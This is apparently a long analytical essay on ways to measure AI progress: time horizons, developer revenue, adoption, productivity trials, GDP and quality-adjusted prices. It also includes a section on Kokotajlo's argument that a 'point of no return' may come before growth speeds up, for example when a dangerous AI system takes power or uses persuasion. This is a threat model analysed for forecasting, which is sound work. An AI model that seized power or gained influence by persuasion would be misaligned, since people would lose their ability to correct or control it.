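Hours of work are arguably more than an arbitrary relabelling of difficulty. Companies pay people by the hour, and a model that completes a 12-hour task saves more labour than one that completes a five-hour task, regardless of how the two compare in difficulty. This is a good reason to care about the exponential growth in task length, but it doesn't show that the underlying ability is growing exponentially. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI itself is improving faster needs another reason to measure progress in hours rather than in the logarithm of hours.

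### Where human time predicts little

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This holds well across METR's software tasks as a whole. But when METR's Kwa and Cheng applied the method to other kinds of work in 2025, they found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. A three-hour film takes a person longer to watch than a three-minute clip, but the question about it may be just as easy.

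In such a case the formula can still produce a number, but the number means very little. Suppose success falls so slowly with length that β is 0.1. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of

10 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.1) ≈ 0.03 seconds

Both values would follow from the same fit, and neither would help anybody decide which tasks to give the model.

The problem extends beyond video. Nguyen and Fithian cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa gives another example from software itself, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours of work, but it did not correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

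Even where the method works, horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A single horizon for AI in general would therefore depend mostly on how much of each kind of work the test included.

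Real work also differs from METR's software tasks in ways that make it harder. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. In the original study, models did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their success rate dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about nine, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. When Naam compared results for the same models, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

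Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, so some of the gap may be conversion error. The companies' estimates also cover different tasks from METR's. Still, a gap of more than 30 times is far larger than the usual uncertainty in METR's horizons, and METR's own results on messy tasks would predict a gap in this direction. The comparison is a strong reason not to use the chart to predict how long a task a company can safely hand over to AI.

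### The case for an outside anchor

Despite these problems, the time horizon has an advantage over most measures of AI performance because it relates a model's ability to the time humans take to do a task. Cotra, who works at METR, calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Nguyen and Fithian use the term "capability anchoring" for the general approach of tying a model's ability to something researchers can observe outside the models. The Lexile Framework, an older example from education, does something similar for reading ability.

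People who have never seen METR's tasks can understand what an hour of a programmer's work means, whereas an Elo rating has no meaning without the pool of competitors, nor does a percentage without the list of questions. Human time also lets researchers replace old tests without starting a new scale. METR could add longer tasks in January 2026 and place them on the same axis as the old ones because it had a human time for each, whereas MMLU and HLE have no common unit. The shared scale works only as well as human times predict how difficult tasks are for AI.

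Measuring tasks by how long they take people becomes harder as models improve. Timing skilled people on a one-month task would cost a month of each person's salary, and most would probably not finish. Long projects also usually involve other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR could not settle this with its original suite, because no task in it involved repeated exchanges with a person.

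It is also unclear whether the trend should stay exponential. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and the doubling time would have to shrink at some point before then. Kwa notes that one AI Futures Project forecasting model is highly sensitive to how this happens. Changing only the assumption about whether each doubling is harder or easier than the last can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

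Human time also measures the size of a task rather than the benefit of having AI do it. A model that succeeds half the time may save hours if its mistakes are easy to spot, but some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, because failures on longer tasks tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Kwa writes that to estimate the time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves.

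## Revenue, adoption and productivity

A time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of human work, but it doesn't show whether anyone gains from giving that work to AI. Economic data come closer to showing this. According to The Star, the stock analyst Mary Meeker moved markets during the internet boom with slides showing the growth of e-commerce and online advertising. Figures on AI companies' sales, their customers and the wider economy could play a similar role for AI.

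### The case for counting money

Money forms a ratio scale, and it adds up across different kinds of work. A system that saves a law firm $300 on drafting and $200 on translation has saved it $500, whereas nobody can add points on a mathematics test to Elo points. Customers who pay for AI give up something else they could have bought, so their spending is evidence that they value it.

Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis and concludes that economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress. In Lewis's view, what customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. The main indicators are AI developers' revenue, the number of people and firms using AI, output per hour of work, and gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the final goods and services a country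 produces in a year.

### Developers' revenue

AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

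Annualised revenue, or run-rate revenue, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Companies calculate it differently. Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges, and warns that the result is neither revenue under standard accounting rules nor a forecast (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of customers' usage (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026).

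| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | That quarter times four | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $68 billion | about $81 billion (end of October) |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion (end of November) |

A growing company's annualised run rate will usually exceed four times its last quarter's revenue, because it is based on a later month with higher revenue. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026), which fits the quarterly figure well. A chart that mixed the two measures would show growth that did not occur.

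Quarterly accounts are more reliable. Anthropic's revenue for July to September rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

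OpenAI's growth changed even more abruptly. Its revenue jumped nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped for. Landymore, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, attributes this mainly to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so its reception can explain at most part of the two-month standstill.

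OpenAI released its 700-odd mathematical proofs that October, but measured by revenue it made no progress that autumn. Todd's forecasts show the same mismatch between capability and revenue. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of what they had reached by September. Todd also expected leading developers to have annualised revenue of $225 billion by the end of the year, but the latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $131 billion.

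### Price, quantity and value without a price

Revenue is price times quantity, so it can fall even when people use a product more. Suppose a developer sells 100 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million and takes in $500 million. It then halves the price, and customers buy 150 trillion tokens a month. Monthly revenue falls 25% to $375 million, although use has risen 50% and the model is no worse.

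In a milder case, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to its accounts. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced the increase by about $600 million, so the same usage at the old prices would have raised revenue by about $6 billion. But some of that usage might not have occurred at the old prices.

Price cuts may raise revenue across the industry. According to a summary of Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy*, every 10% drop in token prices increases usage by 12% to 18%. Revenue would then grow by about 1% to 6% (0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 and 0.9 × 1.18 = 1.062). If this pattern held for larger cuts, halving the price would at least double usage. One developer could still lose revenue if its rivals cut prices too. Models have also been improving as prices fell, so it is hard to know how much of the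 extra usage comes from lower prices.

Adding up the revenue of many companies can also count the same spending twice. If a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool and the tool's maker pays a model developer $60 of that, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the customer spent only $100. Totals for the industry therefore depend on which companies an analyst includes. The summary of Exponential View's research gives revenue of $110 billion for 2025 and a projected $175 billion for 2026, a rise of 59%. It also reports that quarterly growth has held at around 35% for over a year, a rate that would more than triple revenue in 12 months. The two growth rates presumably describe different things, and a forecaster would get very different trends from them.

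Companies can also increase revenue by selling below cost. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a quarter when its revenue was $10 billion. Advertising further complicates the use of revenue as a metric, because ad income depends on how many people see the ads and what advertisers will pay. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses when asked about its slowdown.

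Revenue also leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price, which economists call consumer surplus. If someone would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but pays $20, the surplus is $30. For a free product, the whole benefit is surplus.

In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure the value of generative AI to its users by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without it for a month. The average among users was $98. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, while the main developers' revenue from American users in 2024 was around $7 billion. Answers to such questions are rough, but survey error alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Revenue may therefore be a poor guide even to AI's total value, which it seems best suited to measure.

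### Users and firms

Counting users avoids the problem of price, but the result depends on how use is defined. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. In August 2025, the US Census Bureau found that 9.7% of American firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The Census Bureau asked a narrower question and surveys businesses of all sizes, most of them small. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4%.

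All these shares are capped at 100%, and they will stop rising well before AI stops improving, just as the share of offices with internet access levelled off while the internet kept changing. They also don't distinguish a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its letters from one that has agents writing most of its software. Of the more than 11,900 customers who each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, only about 250 brought in $10 million or more.

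Adoption can rise without any change in the models. A hospital may wait for a regulator to approve a diagnostic tool before using it, and a bank may forbid its staff to paste documents into a chatbot until its lawyers have read the contract. Use can also grow as people learn which of their tasks a new model can do, which often takes months.

Some analysts count tokens instead of users, which captures how heavily people use AI. Exponential View puts the global volume at more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month. But an agent that tries five approaches before one works uses more tokens than an agent that succeeds at once, and it is no more useful. Exponential View also finds that agents consume 1,200 times as much compute as chat, so a shift from chat to agents could raise usage far more than it raises value.

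### Experiments on productivity

Productivity is output per hour of work. Researchers can measure AI's effect on it directly by letting some people use AI and comparing them with others who can't. The best-known examples are METR's trials with software developers. The first trial found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI.

Between February and June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time.

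Random assignment makes this good evidence that the tools slowed these developers down. But the developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. The projects also had high coding standards, and the developers had to check and repair whatever the model wrote.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took about 4% less. Both results were consistent with no effect. Many developers had by then become reluctant to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks for this reason. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial may have underestimated the benefit. METR considered the data too unreliable for a precise figure, and its estimate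 of a 20% speed-up is best read as a judgment of the effect's likely direction and rough size.

A more capable model does not always raise productivity more. In an earlier study, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant used an early model from OpenAI's GPT family, much weaker than the models expert programmers used in METR's first trial. Yet the support workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. The weaker model did more for them than the stronger models did for the programmers because the jobs and the people were different.

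### Why GDP moves late

GDP covers the whole economy, including gains that don't appear in AI developers' accounts. AI's effect on it has been small so far. Todd, who thinks most forecasters underestimated AI progress, agrees that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared.

Suppose AI assists with 5.7% of work tasks and all tasks take equally long. If AI halves the time those tasks take, it saves 2.85% of total working time. If it reduces their time to zero, it still saves only 5.7%. An enormous improvement in the tasks AI already assists with would therefore raise output less than a modest improvement that let it assist with many more.

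Real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation, also hides some progress because statisticians weight each product's growth by how much people spend on it. Suppose translation accounts for 1% of spending, AI cuts its price by 99%, and people buy ten times as much. Spending on translation falls to a tenth of what it was, so further improvements in translation get about a tenth of the weight. Statisticians can also miss quality improvements altogether, as Nordhaus found for the price of light.

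### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) raised a more basic objection. He argued that defining transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, as many researchers then did, could lead people to look for the most important changes too late. Paul Christiano, for example, had proposed calling the arrival of advanced AI slow if world output doubled within four years before it first doubled within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so.

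Kokotajlo argues that the important date for forecasters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This might happen when a dangerous system takes power, or years earlier.

The next premise is that better AI would cause faster growth, rather than the reverse. Kokotajlo compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperature. Better AI would also cause the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after a different delay. An AI good at politics or persuasion could be dangerous even if it could not run a factory.

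Kokotajlo then gives reasons why the economic effects could take longer. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design products, test them and build factories, often in competition with established firms. AI would also have to be cheaper than the workers it replaced. A single system that cost a million dollars a day could not replace many workers, but a political faction might find it well worth the price. Governments might also keep their best systems for themselves, in which case those systems would hardly appear in GDP.

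The point of no return could therefore come before growth speeds up, at the same time or afterwards. Kokotajlo does not claim to know which, so anyone who uses GDP as a proxy has to show that the two will happen close together in time.

European conquest is a partial precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on this comparison, and one case shows only that conquest can come before rapid growth.

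Defenders of GDP can answer that every proxy is imperfect and that GDP is at least concrete. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise one that misses it. That is reasonable when deciding what to worry about, but forecasters need measurements to extrapolate a trend.

Another reply is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and that an AI able to do that much could probably also cause a point of no return. His answer depends heavily on the 30% figure, which is a guess. If automating 5% of tasks were enough to visibly change growth, the economic data would give more warning.

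In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, since growth would presumably speed up in a few places first. He also accepted that the market value of leading AI projects is a significantly better proxy. Share prices can respond long before output does. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which no one could have predicted from any measure of current production. But a valuation reflects investors' beliefs about future profits and competition as well as facts about AI.

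Forecasters can also try to remove the adoption delay from an economic measure. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2022. Its main measure of speed is how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of these tasks to being able to automate all of them. Fixed weights prevent a task from losing importance merely because AI has made it cheap. But somebody has to judge what AI could do if firms used it fully, so forecasters still need tests.

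Kokotajlo's argument is strongest against using GDP as an early warning, but it does not show that GDP is a bad measure of how much AI has changed the economy. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* similarly argues that reasons to expect a slow economic impact are not reasons to expect slow progress in AI's capabilities.

### Tests made of paid work

Some researchers test AI on economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations, such as lawyer, nurse and film editor, in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI chose occupations that involve mostly knowledge work and have large total wages. Professionals with 14 years of experience on average wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task comes with reference files and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet.

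Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the expert's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A score of 83% does not mean that AI could do 83% of these jobs, because the tasks came with full instructions and allowed only one attempt, whereas employees often have to find out what a client wants.

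The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average, and half had taken more than 11 hours. Human judges compared each AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

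AI agents scored 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, two tests of paid work released a month apart. The gap shows how much scores depend on the choice of jobs. GDPval contains more documents and shorter tasks, while many projects in the Remote Labor Index require an agent to produce and inspect video or three-dimensional models. The standards also differ, because a judge can prefer the AI's product in a comparison and still think that neither product would satisfy a client. The 2.5% score is for agents available in October 2025, and developers have since released far stronger ones.

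Weighting tasks by price would not settle which score to use. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 jobs worth $10 each and none of ten jobs worth $1,000 each. It completes 82% of the jobs but earns only 8% of the available money. The second figure is closer to economic value at today's prices. But once agents can do the $10 jobs for a few cents, clients will stop paying $10 for them, so AI progress will change the weights used to measure it.

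### Whether economic indicators are the least bad summary

Lewis is right that economic indicators are more clearly connected to things people care about. Someone who learns that a benchmark score has doubled may reasonably ask why it matters, but few would ask that about unemployment. Most accounts of how AI might transform society include large economic changes at some point.

These indicators diverge, though, as Lewis also recognises. Anthropic's revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year, adoption has grown much more slowly, productivity trials have found both gains and losses, and GDP has barely responded. The choice of indicator therefore largely determines whether AI progress looks explosive or hardly visible.

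Revenue, adoption and productivity are better measures of AI's effects than of how fast the technology is improving. A company deciding whether to buy AI tools should care more about a productivity trial with its own staff than about any benchmark. A government that wants to know whether its tax revenues are at risk should watch employment and wages. These data are less useful for forecasting what next year's models will be able to do, because they arrive late and combine the models' abilities with prices, regulation, habits and competition. Economists can separate out some of these factors by tracking how much a fixed level of performance costs, so that a price cut counts as progress instead of lost revenue.

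## The price of a fixed level of capability

When economists track the price of a fixed level of performance over time, they call it a quality-adjusted price. Nordhaus calculated such prices for computing and light.

### Two ways to hold quality fixed

In the threshold method, an analyst picks a benchmark score and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The table gives invented prices for five models, and each model's price stays the same after release.

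| Model | Release | Score | Price per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | 72% | $8.00 |
| B | July 2025 | 85% | $10.00 |
| C | July 2025 | 71% | $2.00 |
| D | January 2026 | 86% | $5.00 |
| E | January 2026 | 74% | $0.50 |

The lowest price of scoring at least 70% fell from $8 in January 2025 to $2 in July and $0.50 in January 2026. With the first price set to 100, the index runs 100, 25, 6.25, a 16-fold fall in a year. A score of 80% had no price in January 2025 because no system could reach it. Its price halved between July and January 2026, which is equivalent to a fourfold fall per year.

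A matched-model index, which tracks the price of each model over time, would show no change in this example because every price drop comes from a new model. Zhu notes in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method to price software in its consumer price index.

Real developers behave much like the invented ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The posted price of a model with private weights changed in only 4.8% of months. Customers moved to newer models instead, and a typical leading model lost half its share of revenue in the twelve weeks after its launch period.

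The regression method uses every model on sale, not only the cheapest. It fits an equation such as

ln(p) = α + β · θ + δ_t + remainder

where p is a model's price, θ is its capability, β is how steeply prices rise with capability, and δ_t is an effect shared by all models on sale in month t. The change in δ_t from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. It equals

change in average ln(p) − β × change in average θ

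Suppose average prices stay the same while average capability rises by one unit, and β is 0.5. The natural logarithm of the index then falls by 0.5, so the index itself falls by about 39% (e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61).

### Epoch AI's estimate

The best-known recent estimate, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), uses the threshold method and found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of what it was, which is about a 13-fold fall.

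Epoch AI's researchers used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each score and date, they looked for the cheapest way to reach that score, comparing models, reasoning-length settings and token limits. They therefore measured the cost of answering a question, not the price of a token.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall in cost. That is a fall of 80-fold a year or more, which is far from typical.

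How fast costs fall depends on the test. They fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They also fell unevenly over time. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given FrontierMath result changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

How recently models first reached a level matters even more. Roodman and Bye report that costs fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. An earlier Epoch AI study, which used prices per token, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The price of reaching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

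Roodman and Bye also compare AI with older technologies, and find that its price has fallen 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries. This is the ratio of the logarithmic rates of decline. An AI price that falls 13-fold a year halves about every 3.2 months. Battery prices fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, so they halved about every five years. But the comparisons cover very different periods, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives as 2021 to 2026 for AI and 1892 to 1973 for electricity. Five years of AI prices may not be a fair comparison with 81 years of electricity prices, especially as AI prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new.

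### An index for the whole market

Zhu used the regression method to build an index closer to one a statistical agency might publish. It covers text and code models priced by the token. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. To estimate the capability of 782 models, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores using item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together.

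Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Matched-model indices fell by only 7% a year. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline in the quality-adjusted price came from the models on sale becoming more capable.

Half of the cumulative fall came in two months, February and September 2025. The models new to the index included DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu warns that a rate calculated from such a short and uneven record cannot support a forecast.

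The first version of the study, from August 2026, reported a faster fall of about 52% a year (0.73 in logarithms). It included data for August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Zhu found that the index's movement that month reflected the change of source, since the price of the typical model listed in both July and August had not changed. The data in the revised version, from November, therefore end in July.

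### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates lie between Zhu's and Epoch AI's, or above both. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter fell about 70% a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a five- to tenfold fall a year in the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, puts the fall at about 30-fold, using measured costs per task.

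| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Average posted price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models on one marketplace, adjusted for capability | about 3.3-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | A fixed level of benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | about 13-fold |
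| CatalystNeuro | A fixed level of capability, per task | about 30-fold |

Even when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price per token fell by just 37% a year at one level and 57% at a higher one. Comparing average models with the cheapest ones therefore does not fully explain the gap between Zhu and Roodman. The two studies also cover different periods, and Zhu's prices don't account for changes in the number of tokens a question takes.

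The measured price decline also depends on how models are weighted. Zhu's main index weights all models equally, regardless of use, because no public source gives sales for the whole period. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold a year with equal weights and about 22-fold a year when Zhu weighted them by tokens used. Buyers may therefore have gained more than the main index implies, although these models are a small and perhaps unusual group.

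### The capability measure underneath

Holding quality fixed requires a measure of quality, so the difficulties with benchmark scores apply here too. They affect the regression method most, because it multiplies β by the size of a gain in capability, which an ordinal scale does not measure.

Zhu tested how much this matters. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Zhu could check nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, which could mean that test questions had leaked into training data. Zhu then re-estimated capability without those six, and the ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998).

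Removing the benchmarks changed the price index a great deal. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 59% to 32%. With the study's main treatment of measurement error, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the benchmarks left the models in almost the same order but changed the gaps between them, and the rate of price decline depends on those gaps.

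The threshold method avoids this problem because it only requires a model to score at least, say, 75% on one test, but it still depends on the test's validity. If a developer trains a small, cheap model on questions like those in GPQA Diamond, that model may reach 75% without matching the older model's ability in a laboratory. Some of the measured fall in price would then come from better test preparation. The venture capital firm a16z gave a similar warning about its own estimate of a tenfold yearly fall, which was based on MMLU scores.

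### From tokens to finished work

Developers usually post prices per million tokens, but a user pays for all the tokens a model uses to finish a job. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 5,000 on a question, while a newer one costs $2 per million and uses 50,000. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the cost of an attempt has doubled from 5 cents to 10.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) also accounts for accuracy by measuring the expected cost of a correct answer. If the older model is right half the time and the newer one 80% of the time, a correct answer costs 5/0.5 = 10 cents from the older model and 10/0.8 = 12.5 cents from the newer one. This assumes that the user can recognise a wrong answer at no cost and that each new attempt is equally likely to succeed. *The Price of Progress* reports that, by this measure, costs fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics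 problems, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024.

Zhu also tried to track the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, so Zhu could not check whether a model's token use had changed before then. Zhu's analysis does not refute Epoch AI's result, because it included only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's data.

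Even the cost of a correct benchmark answer leaves out much of the cost of real work. A company that uses an AI agent to update its software also pays for failed attempts, automated tests and the engineer who approves the result. If the model's charges make up $1 of a $20 job and fall to almost nothing, the job still costs about $19.

### Margins and subsidies

Prices can also fall without any technical improvement. If a developer's costs stay the same but its gross margin shrinks from 80% of the price to 20%, the price falls fourfold. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that such price cuts stop once competition has brought prices close to cost, while technical progress could continue longer.

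Its proposed remedy is to look at open models, which any company with suitable hardware can run and sell. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. This is a sensible check, though hardware also gets cheaper, and the lowest price may come from a provider selling at a loss to win customers.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's article made the related objection that investors have paid for part of the price fall by covering AI companies' losses. OpenAI's large operating losses make this plausible. But part of those losses may come from research and training, so they do not show that the company sells answers below the cost of producing them. Subsidies are unlikely to explain most of a 725-fold fall, because the developer would have had to start with an enormous margin or end up charging a tiny fraction of its costs.

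Posted prices can also miss price cuts, because large customers often negotiate discounts that are seldom public. If those discounts grew, the prices companies paid fell faster than Zhu's index.

### Abilities with no earlier price

A level of performance has no price until some model reaches it. a16z could track the price of an MMLU score of 83 only from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4's release, which many users would consider the larger advance, appears in that series only as the starting point.

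When a capability first goes on sale, it has no earlier price to compare with. Economists call this the new-goods problem. One solution is to estimate a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product, and count the drop from that to the first actual price as a gain. For work that people already do, a forecaster could start from their wages. If a translator charges $200 for a document and the first adequate AI system charges $20, the price has fallen tenfold. But there is no obvious wage for proving a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades.

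The regression method assigns every new model a price change, but for a model more capable than any existing one, it must assume that the relationship between price and capability among existing models still holds. If the new model can do a kind of work that none of the others could, the method may greatly undervalue it.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may need a lot of computation to solve newly possible tasks, but argues that these tasks need not stay expensive, because the price of a given capability falls quickly. Average spending per task could therefore keep rising even as every fixed level of performance gets cheaper, because users keep moving to harder tasks.

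The price of a fixed task is measured on a ratio scale, so halving it means the same for a cheap task as for an expensive one. This makes it a better basis for a law of technological progress than a benchmark score, and Farmer and Lafond's forecasting methods would apply to it directly. But it is hard to keep the task fixed for decades, because few people will care in 2040 what it costs to match GPT-4. A statistician could switch to a higher level of capability and link the two price series at a date when both levels had prices, but the result would depend on when the switch was made. By Roodman and Bye's figures, a statistician who often switched to newly reached levels would record much faster price falls than one who stayed with old levels.

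The price of a fixed level of performance is what matters to a hospital that can't yet afford to have an AI model check every patient's notes. It is a good guide to how quickly existing abilities will spread, provided it includes the whole cost of the work. It does not measure the progress of the best models. Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, yet METR found in June that it could no longer use its hardest software tasks to set an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do.

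## Composite indices and the units they produce

A composite index is one number computed from many benchmarks. Zhu's price study used one to compare the capability of hundreds of models, and Naam converted another into time horizons. An index can outlast any single test because its makers can add harder tests as models master the old ones. But combining results from different tests requires a common unit, which index makers create by averaging scores or estimating an underlying ability.

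### Weighted averages

The simpler method is to give each test a weight and average the scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, builds its Intelligence Index this way. The choice of weights can determine which model ranks first.

| Model | Coding test | Writing test | Index with equal weights | Index with writing at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75.0 | 67.5 |
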